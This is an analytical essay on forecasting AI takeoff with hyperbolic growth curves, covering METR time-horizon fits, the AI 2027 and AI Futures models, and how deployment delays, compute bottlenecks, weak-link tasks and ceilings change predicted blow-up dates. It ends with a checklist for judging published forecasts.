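A better test is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts them best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves and four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It tested each curve's predictions up to a year ahead, focusing on six months. Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the measures. It had not on WeirdML, possibly because that benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't trained models for.

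Two straight lines predicted those three measures best, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. As in Hanson's dispute with the hyperbola, but on a scale of three years, a jump followed by steady growth does at least as well as smooth acceleration.

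### A published hyperbola and its dates

*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* appeared on the forum LessWrong shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and it gives a fit for each of five values of q. The last column of the table is calculated from those fits and shows the growth rate each one implies at GPT-5's release, expressed as a doubling time.

| q | B | Blow-up date | Time from a one-month horizon to blow-up | Doubling time in August 2025 |
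|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day | 63 days |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month | 94 days |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months | 107 days |
| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months | 114 days |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months | 119 days |

The first three dates have passed. The post notes that the third coincidentally fell two days after von Foerster's. With q at 3, the horizon should have reached one month in late July 2026, but it was about a week in November.

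Each increase of 1 in q moves the date by about half a year, and the fit kept improving as q increased, so the data gave no reason to stop at any particular value. The post ruled out values above 3 because exponents in comparable physical systems are usually close to 1, and because a system that can do month-long tasks should be only a few months from doing tasks of any length. The date therefore came more from these arguments about q than from METR's measurements.

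The claim that a hyperbola fit better than an exponential was also wrong. The post had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the errors in the horizons. Fitting logarithms gives a 10% miss the same weight for every model, so it allows larger misses, in minutes, on the latest ones. When a reader, gjm, fitted both curves the same way, the exponential's error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q at 2, and the post's author added a correction. The corrected exponential doubles every 137 days, the value that the last column of the table approaches as q rises.

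The choice of points matters as much as q. If B is fixed, two measurements are enough to give a date, since the time left after the second is

(t2 − t1)/((H2/H1)^B − 1)

With B set to one third, the curve fitted to GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 blows up in October 2026. Using the ends of Opus 4.6's confidence interval instead gives May 2026 or August 2027. Replacing Opus 4.6 with GPT-6 Astra, at 40 hours in November 2026, gives September 2027.

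### A singularity on a Tuesday

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking 2026 essay by Pedersen, applies this kind of fit to five series and gets a date in 2034 that is exact to the millisecond. The series are scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written by GitHub's assistant Copilot, and the number of arXiv papers on "emergent" AI behavior. Pedersen fits

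y = k/(T − t) + c

to each series, which amounts to fixing B at 1 and adding a constant.

Fitting all five series with a shared date T puts the best date at the edge of whatever range the search covers. Pedersen therefore looks for series that fit best at some finite date and worse on either side of it. Only the count of papers qualifies, and without it the date goes back to the edge of the search. Copilot's share has two data points, so a curve with two free constants passes through both whatever T is. Three of the MMLU scores turned out to be wrong, and correcting them left the date unchanged to the millisecond.

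Pedersen acknowledges all this and concludes that it is human excitement about AI that is growing hyperbolically. The same data and formula always give the same date, down to the millisecond, but that precision doesn't show how far the date would move if B were 0.5 or if the papers used a different word.

A total can accelerate even when each of its components grows at a constant rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The slope estimator, applied to the first two figures, gives a B of 0.21 and a blow-up in mid-2028. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If both companies kept growing at those rates, combined growth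 would never exceed tenfold a year.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the best-known forecast to use an accelerating time horizon. In one version of its timeline model, each doubling of the horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to a B of −log2(0.9), or about 0.15. All the doublings together take ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes four months, the blow-up is 40 months away. It would be 80 months away if each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, and 27 months away if each took 15% less.

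In this result, the time until the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on today's horizon. A model limited to one-minute tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one limited to one-hour tasks, as long as their next doublings took equally long. Today's horizon affects only the time needed to reach a finite horizon. To reach a one-month horizon, taken as 167 working hours, the one-hour model needs 22 months and the one-minute model needs 30. With a constant four-month doubling time, they would need 30 and 53 months, respectively.

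The blogger titotal made this a central objection in a June 2025 critique, arguing that a curve that must soon reach infinity wherever it starts barely depends on the measurement being extrapolated. titotal also argued that the forecasters hadn't justified the curve or checked it properly against earlier data. In reply, the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended acceleration in general. Lifland argued that an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the doublings have to speed up at some point. That is a reasonable argument for expecting B to rise above zero eventually, but it doesn't establish that B was already 0.15 in 2025.

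The early evidence went against the forecast. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* read the accelerating line as predicting a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of the year. GPT-5's horizon at the time was 25 minutes.

The 10% rule looks better over a longer period. METR's original trend amounts to about ten doublings in the six years to March 2025. The rule fits that trend if the next doubling takes 3.9 months, and it then predicts a 50% horizon of about 100 hours 20 months later. The seven-month exponential predicts 6 hours. The reported horizon is a work week, or about 40 hours, so the accelerating curve's prediction is 2.6 times the reported value and the exponential's is almost seven times too low. But an exponential that switched to a four-month doubling time in March 2025 would predict 27 hours, which is closer than either. The measure is also open to dispute.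 *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support so far for a blow-up in METR's series, but it finds more when models must match people's success rate on long tasks instead of a fixed 50%.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and tried to measure whether AI progress there was accelerating. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

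The figure rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9.

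METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

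To turn the speed-up into an exponent, a forecaster has to know how much capability rose in the meantime. If each point on the index stands for the same percentage rise in capability, then roughly

B = ln(speed-up)/ln(rise in capability)

The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 16 months apart. Capability would have risen about fourfold in that time at the software doubling time of 7.6 months derived from Ho and Whitfill's figures. If capability means the time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months, it would have risen about twentyfold. The thousandfold column is for comparison. The calculation allows for growth speeding up within each period.

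| Speed-up | B if capability rose 4-fold | B if 20-fold | B if 1,000-fold | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2039 |
| 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.04 | September 2030 |
| 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 | August 2029 |
| 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 | March 2028 |
| 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.09 | around November 2027 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.14 | February 2027 |

The assumed rise strongly affects the exponent but has no effect on the blow-up date, because a larger rise over the same 16 months means a smaller B and a proportionally larger g0, and the date depends only on B times g0. A forecaster can therefore get a date from METR's estimate without defining capability. The date does depend on the speed-up, and METR's plausible range for the speed-up gives dates that span more than three and a half years.

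All of these dates assume that progress sped up smoothly and will continue to. If it instead jumped to a faster steady pace when reasoning models arrived, as in Epoch AI's best-fitting curve, the same speed-up implies no blow-up. Another measurement in 2027 could help distinguish these two cases, because on the hyperbola with a speed-up of 1.9, progress would be twice as fast at the end of April 2027 as at the end of October 2026.

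### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the AI 2027 model with one that simulates how automation speeds up research. The project also uses simpler curves. For one from earlier in 2026, it assumes that the factor by which AI speeds up coding, minus 1, grows exponentially, so the speedup never becomes infinite in finite time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current factor at 2, with 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Subtracting 1 gives starting values of 1 and 0.04, which are nearly five doublings apart.

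In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their group's forecasts five days after METR's report. They put the part of the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI.

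| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight line through AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Exponential in staff's own estimates of AI's help | mid-2028 |

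Only the first of these methods models how automation feeds back into progress, and its date is less reliable than it looks. Keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate meant discarding more than 96% of them, even from the most aggressive forecast. Such a low match rate suggests something is wrong with the model's equations, and the remaining runs still use those equations. The update lists possible mistakes without settling on one. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later, because most of the remaining runs had faster growth than that.

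Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and notes that small changes in acceleration can dramatically shift when things happen.

METR's estimate is stronger evidence about when takeoff starts than about how fast it goes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he updated only slightly on the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back a larger workforce. Overall, he updated strongly towards early full automation and moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards.

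### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Six weeks before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop was far too weak to run away. He estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepted that AI already helps to improve AI and expected very fast progress, but he argued that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

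On a scale where a strength of 1 is enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself, Naam's estimate is 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, a 1% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of 0.1% to 0.2%. Those gains lead to smaller ones in turn, and the total improvement is 1/(1 − strength) times the original. If computing power and staff kept growing as before, AI would progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast as it otherwise would.

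METR's estimate implies a stronger loop. On this rough calculation, a speed-up of 1.7 times requires a strength of 0.41, at least twice Naam's figure but still less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. So both can be right that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet. But the direction of change counts against Naam, because the 1.2-times speed-up that the AI Futures Project tried for May 2026 corresponds to a strength of 0.17, within his range, while the figure for November is well outside it.

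Naam later criticized the measurements in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's series with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work done inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times either company's figure.

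A constant 33-fold gap would delay any given capability by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, without changing B or the blow-up date. A widening gap would mean that performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on the benchmark, so a curve fitted to the benchmark would give too early a date. Naam reports that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, though that is only a few months of data from one company.

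## Checking for delays, bottlenecks and limits

The blow-up formula assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately, that extra AI labor always has enough computing power and human help, and that there is always more to discover. Correcting these assumptions sometimes only postpones the blow-up and sometimes removes it. Even if the curve never becomes infinite, it can still rise a thousandfold within two or three years.

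### Generation time

A new AI system can't speed up research until someone has trained, tested and deployed it. In August 2026, Ord argued that forecasters had neglected this generation time, the time from one improvement to the next one it makes possible. The power law has no term for it and treats improvement as continuous.

One of his cases is dx/dt = x², in which x reaches infinity after one year if it starts at 1 and time is in years. Suppose instead that improvement comes in yearly rounds, each of which adds x² to x. Over five years, x then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. This growth is double-exponential and its doubling time falls towards zero, but x never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a limited number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

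Ord proves that such a model blows up only if the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The total duration is finite if the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, but infinite if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

If rounds shorten too slowly, growth never blows up (reaches infinity in finite time), however large the gain per round. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies the level x by 2^x. Starting from 1, x passes 10^600 after four rounds, or about two units of time, but it never blows up. In another, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to x. Starting from 1, x reaches only about 3 after four rounds, but it blows up after about 100 units of time.

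Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that runs it as an agent, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip lithography could take decades. The fastest improvement loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops keep making progress.

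If rounds have a minimum length and each improves AI by a fixed percentage, growth speeds up until the rounds reach that minimum and then becomes exponential. Suppose the first round takes three months, each later round takes 10% less time than the last, and every round makes AI 30% better. With no minimum, the blow-up comes after 30 months. If no round can take less than a week, the growth rate stops rising after about 28 months, when AI is about 700 times better than at the start and improving more than 800,000-fold a year.

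### A fixed deployment delay

In October 2026, Li and colleagues added a delay to the equation for automated AI research. Software quality, A, still determines how hard the next improvement is to find, but the AI workforce depends on the software that existed D months earlier:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−beta) × (k A(t−D))^lambda

Any fixed delay of D months prevents a blow-up, whatever the returns ratio r. During the first D months, the workforce depends only on software that already exists, so progress is finite. That progress determines the workforce for the next D months, so the workforce is finite then too, and the same reasoning applies to every later period.

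The table shows solutions to their equation with the constants from Chan and colleagues. Lambda is 1.40, beta is 1.01, and software initially improves at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. All times are in months.

| Delay | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 16.65 |
| 1 month | 12.5 | 22.7 | 27.9 | never |
| 3 months | 16.4 | 32.8 | 43.4 | never |
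| Steady doubling every 4.5 months, for comparison | 14.9 | 44.8 | 89.7 | never |

A one-month delay adds seven months to the time for a thousandfold improvement, because the feedback goes around the loop many times and is delayed each time. With a three-month delay, the first tenfold improvement takes longer than it would under steady doubling, because the AI workforce stays at its original size for three months while improvements get harder to find. Growth then accelerates and overtakes the steady case. In the long run, the logarithm of A doubles every 2.1 months with a one-month delay and every 6.4 months with a three-month delay.

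A delay of one day would also remove the blow-up, but it would hardly change the first thousandfold improvement. The length of the delay therefore matters much more to a forecast than whether there is one. Li and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback channel, so a forecaster still has to judge whether fast loops such as scaffold redesign can keep producing gains by themselves.

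### Running out of computing power

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor. Economists describe how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per worker. The constant-elasticity formula that Hanson used to join growth modes can also combine computing power, K, and labor, L, into research effort:

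F = (w K^p + (1−w) L^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Here w is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^w L^(1−w). When σ is below 1, p is negative, so the labor term vanishes as L grows and research effort approaches a limit set by K.

In the next table, K stays at 1, L starts at 1 and w is 0.5. The last three columns show the results of using this research effort in the software equation without the delay. AI labor grows in proportion to software quality, and lambda, beta and the starting speed are the same as before.

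| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times | Effort with unlimited labor | Software 10 times better | Software 1,000 times better | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 501 | unlimited | 16 months | 30 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited | 18 months | 45 months | 52 months |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited | 22 months | 13 years | never |
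| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 | 23 months | 22 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 31 months | about 220 years | never |

The choice of σ changes the time to a tenfold improvement by a factor of two, but it can increase the time to a thousandfold improvement from 30 months to more than two centuries. A compute bottleneck may therefore be barely visible in early data and still determine how far the process goes.

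*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for a blow-up with fixed computing power. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r(1−w) must be above 1, so with r at 1.39, the weight on computing power, w, must be below 28%. If σ is below 1, beta must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Human researchers alone could then produce a blow-up, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

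Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow a blow-up. But larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

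Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing power was always a third of its training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate provides little evidence about what happens when that number changes. Calculating computing prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar.

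The disagreement is partly about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If an experiment on a model a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain like this doesn't change the condition for a blow-up. To change it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

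Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates of σ inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Computing power needn't stay fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. But the two chip loops have longer generation times, so if software progress depends on them, the blow-up may still happen but much later.

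Diverting AI labor to other work, such as safety research, can also postpone or prevent the blow-up. In the undelayed equation from Li and colleagues, a company that always diverts half its AI workforce postpones the blow-up from 16.65 months to about 44. If the diverted share rises with capability, to 47% when software is ten times better and 85% when it is a thousand times better, growth becomes exponential and never blows up.

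### Tasks AI can't do

Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of takeoff, centered on partial automation. Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He assumed that the second would need about 10,000 times as much effective training compute as the first, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. His median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years.

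In his sensitivity analysis, the size of this gap was one of the inputs that most affected takeoff speed. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes four years and a 100-fold gap takes two. The 10,000-fold figure was a judgment, though, and no historical series could establish it precisely.

The remaining human tasks can also limit how much AI speeds up research, as sequential work limits the speedup from parallel computing in Amdahl's law. If every project needs fixed proportions of different tasks and people still do 10% of them, research goes at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. A blow-up requires the human share to keep shrinking towards zero. With lambda at 1.40 and beta at 1.01, each 1% improvement in AI must shrink that share by more than about 0.72%.

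*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of software progress. Greater efficiency provides more AI labor from the same computing power, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, more copies of the same AI soon stop helping, and further acceleration depends on greater capability. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so a forecaster has to check for those separately.

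Economists call tasks that hold back everything else weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and two co-authors found in 2017 that automating research could in principle cause a singularity, but that hard-to-improve sectors would limit growth in practice. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

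Weak links matter a lot in these models. For example, if software accounts for 2% of spending and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, applied a model of this kind to the US economy. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation contributed to growth mainly by moving tasks from workers to faster-improving machines. They attribute about half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

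Their forecasts are much slower than those of software models. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But in their fastest scenario, the economy is growing 13% a year by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). That blog post predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier.

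That range suggests that the pace of automation matters at least as much as whether weak links exist. Davidson and colleagues make the same point in reply to the weak-links argument. Both sides can be right under their own assumptions. Jones and Tonetti's historical data are good evidence that slow tasks have held back growth, but weaker evidence about how quickly AI will take over those tasks.

Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes measuring the share of tasks AI performs in each research field, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Many models simplify this. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, uses one constant for how well AI and human labor substitute for each other, although according to its documentation the real pattern is probably more complex and changes over time.

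The slow tasks may also matter more to the economy than to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Software progress could accelerate while economic growth hardly changes, so a blow-up date for software isn't a forecast of gross world product.

### Ceilings

Growth heading for a ceiling can still look hyperbolic at first, as the logistic equations showed. Ord's possible limits include the best achievable algorithms and silicon chips, and training data that leave out much of what people know. A limit on how fast capability can grow, rather than on how high it can go, makes growth linear if capability can rise by only a fixed amount each year, or exponential if its percentage growth rate has a maximum.

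The next table adds ceilings to the no-delay example, in which B is 0.39. In the rows marked "late", the ceiling multiplies the growth rate by 1 − x/K, where K is the ceiling as a multiple of the starting level. In the last row, the ceiling multiplies the growth rate by (1 − ln x/ln K)², so progress gets harder with every doubling. Times are in months.

| Ceiling, K | How it slows growth | 10 times | 1,000 times |
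|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| 1,000,000 | late | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| 1,100 | late | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| 100 | late | 10.2 | never |
| 1,000,000 | with every doubling | 11.5 | 23.2 |

A ceiling that starts to slow progress late hardly delays even a target just 10% below it. But if each doubling is harder than the one before, a ceiling a thousand times higher than the target still adds almost eight months. A forecast should therefore state both where the ceiling is and how early it starts to slow progress.

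Parts of an AI system can also reach their own limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve only twofold. They also consider a system that needs two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI reduces one process's share to zero, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Progress could accelerate for a while as AI improves the easier process, then stall until it can improve the other, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

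### Rising difficulty combined with delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI progress with delayed feedback and research that gets harder near a ceiling. It measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks. The main quantity, R, measures how much an improvement raises later research productivity relative to how much harder it makes further progress. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, but the effect fades if R is below 1.

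R doesn't depend on how fast research is already going, so more money or researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. An R just above 1 can at first look like ordinary acceleration. Because of the delay, a small lead can't grow at a rate above ln R divided by the length of the cycle, however fast the research is. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the lead takes at least six months to double.

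As capability approaches the ceiling, R falls below 1 again, so self-amplification ends without outside intervention. A new research paradigm could raise the ceiling and start another episode. In the scenarios below, the cycle takes six months, and Burtsev places AGI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) 80% of the way there.

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
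|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Doubling the feedback strength from 3 to 6 shortens the time to AGI by about a third but the time from AGI to superintelligence by more than three quarters. An error in this constant therefore affects the length of takeoff much more than its start. Even a feedback strength of 0.5, which never brings R above 1, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

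The dates themselves are much less useful. Burtsev set the no-feedback case to reach AGI in 2050, based on expert surveys, and chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes because no direct estimates exist. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a closely related threshold. By their rough calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires AI research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising recently.

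Burtsev also shows how physical infrastructure, rather than software feedback, could determine the length of takeoff. If superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, companies have twice what AGI needs when it arrives, and capacity grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, reaching the required capacity would take about 16 years. Takeoff would then last about 16 years whether the feedback constant was 3 or 15. Without the infrastructure limit, it would last 12 years with feedback at 3 and less than six months with feedback at 15.

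### Checklist for a published forecast

1. Look for a finite target, such as a thousandfold improvement. Without one, there is no way to tell whether a delay or ceiling would matter.
2. Find the generation time and its minimum. If the forecast gives neither, add a delay of one to three months and see how far the target date moves. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their current generation times.
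3. Check whether computing power stays fixed and what value of σ the forecast assumes. An equation with only AI labor in it assumes that computing power for experiments never runs short.
4. Ask which tasks people still do and how quickly that share falls. A constant share puts a limit on the speed-up, while a falling share needs evidence for its rate.
5. Check that any extra loops have realistic delays. A model that avoids a compute shortage by producing more chips should include the years it takes to build factories.
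6. Find the ceiling and how gradually it slows progress. If the target is above the ceiling, changing the growth exponent won't rescue the forecast.
7. See whether the forecast is about software, general capability or economic output, and whether the evidence is about the same thing.
8. Rerun the model with each omission added separately and then with all of them together. A forecast that combines a delay with a compute shortage can be much slower than either correction alone would suggest.

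## Turning uncertain constants into a range of dates

A forecaster who has corrected an equation for delays and bottlenecks still has only rough values for its constants. Those values give a range of dates and usually some chance that growth never becomes infinite in finite time, and a forecast should include both.

### A worked example

Suppose AI does all software research from today, and software initially improves at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. The current growth rate g0 is then (ln 2)/4.5, or 0.154 a month, and the blow-up time is 6.49/B months. Suppose also that B is normally distributed around 0.39, the central estimate from Chan and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 0.3 is illustrative and may be too small, since Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision would imply about 0.4 with beta at 1.01.

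A higher B always means an earlier blow-up, so each percentile of B converts directly into a percentile of the date.

| Share of cases that have got there | B | Blow-up | Software 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 25% | 0.59 | 11 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 0.39 | 17 months | 16 months |
| 75% | 0.19 | 35 months | 25 months |
| 90% | 0.006 | 98 years | 44 months |
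| 95% | −0.10 | never | 65 months |

About 31% of cases blow up within a year and another 35% in the second year. About 8% blow up only after five years, and about 10% never do, because B is zero or less. A symmetric range around 17 months can't describe this spread because the later dates extend to infinity, though the times to a thousandfold improvement stay finite.

### Why the average is infinite

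The average waiting time is still infinite after leaving out the cases that never blow up. In the remaining cases B can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the waiting time grows as 1/B. Values of B between 0.001 and 0.01 are rare, but their waits are so long that they add about nine months to the average. Values between 0.0001 and 0.001 are ten times rarer but have waits ten times as long, so they also add about nine months. There are infinitely many further tenfold steps towards zero, and each adds about the same amount.

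A computer simulation will still produce an average, because it uses a limited number of draws. With 10,000 draws from this distribution, the smallest positive B is typically around 0.0002, which puts the blow-up for that draw about 2,700 years away. Running the simulation again would give a different smallest B and could noticeably change the average.

Li and colleagues prove that the average wait is infinite whenever the probability density of B is continuous and above zero at B = 0. The chance of waiting longer than a time t then falls only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling the time roughly halves the chance. In their example, r follows a log-normal distribution that matches the computer vision interval, and growth blows up in 74% of cases. Among those cases, the median wait is 17.3 months, 15% take more than five years, and 7% take more than ten.

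A forecast should therefore give the median, some other percentiles and the share of cases with no blow-up, and make clear whether the median includes those cases. In Li and colleagues' example, 26% of cases never blow up, and including them raises the median from 17.3 months to about 27.

### Uncertainty about the equation and the start date

Uncertainty about which data or equation to use can be larger than the uncertainty in any one estimate. Fitting a log-normal distribution to each of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals for r gives a 51% chance of a blow-up for reinforcement learning, 74% for computer vision and 97% for language models. Their simplest adjustment for fixed computing power divides r by three, which lowers the language model figure to about 7%.

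A forecaster who finds both assumptions equally plausible should put the chance at 52%. But the forecast should also give the 97% and the 7%, because a reader who sees only the 52% can't tell that evidence about computing power would move it towards one of them.

The start date is also uncertain. Suppose AI is equally likely to take over all the research at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2029, and B has the same normal distribution as before. The median date for the blow-up is then April 2030, and the middle half of cases runs from March 2029 to September 2031. That range spans about 29 months, compared with 18 if B were exactly 0.39. The chance of no blow-up is still 10%.

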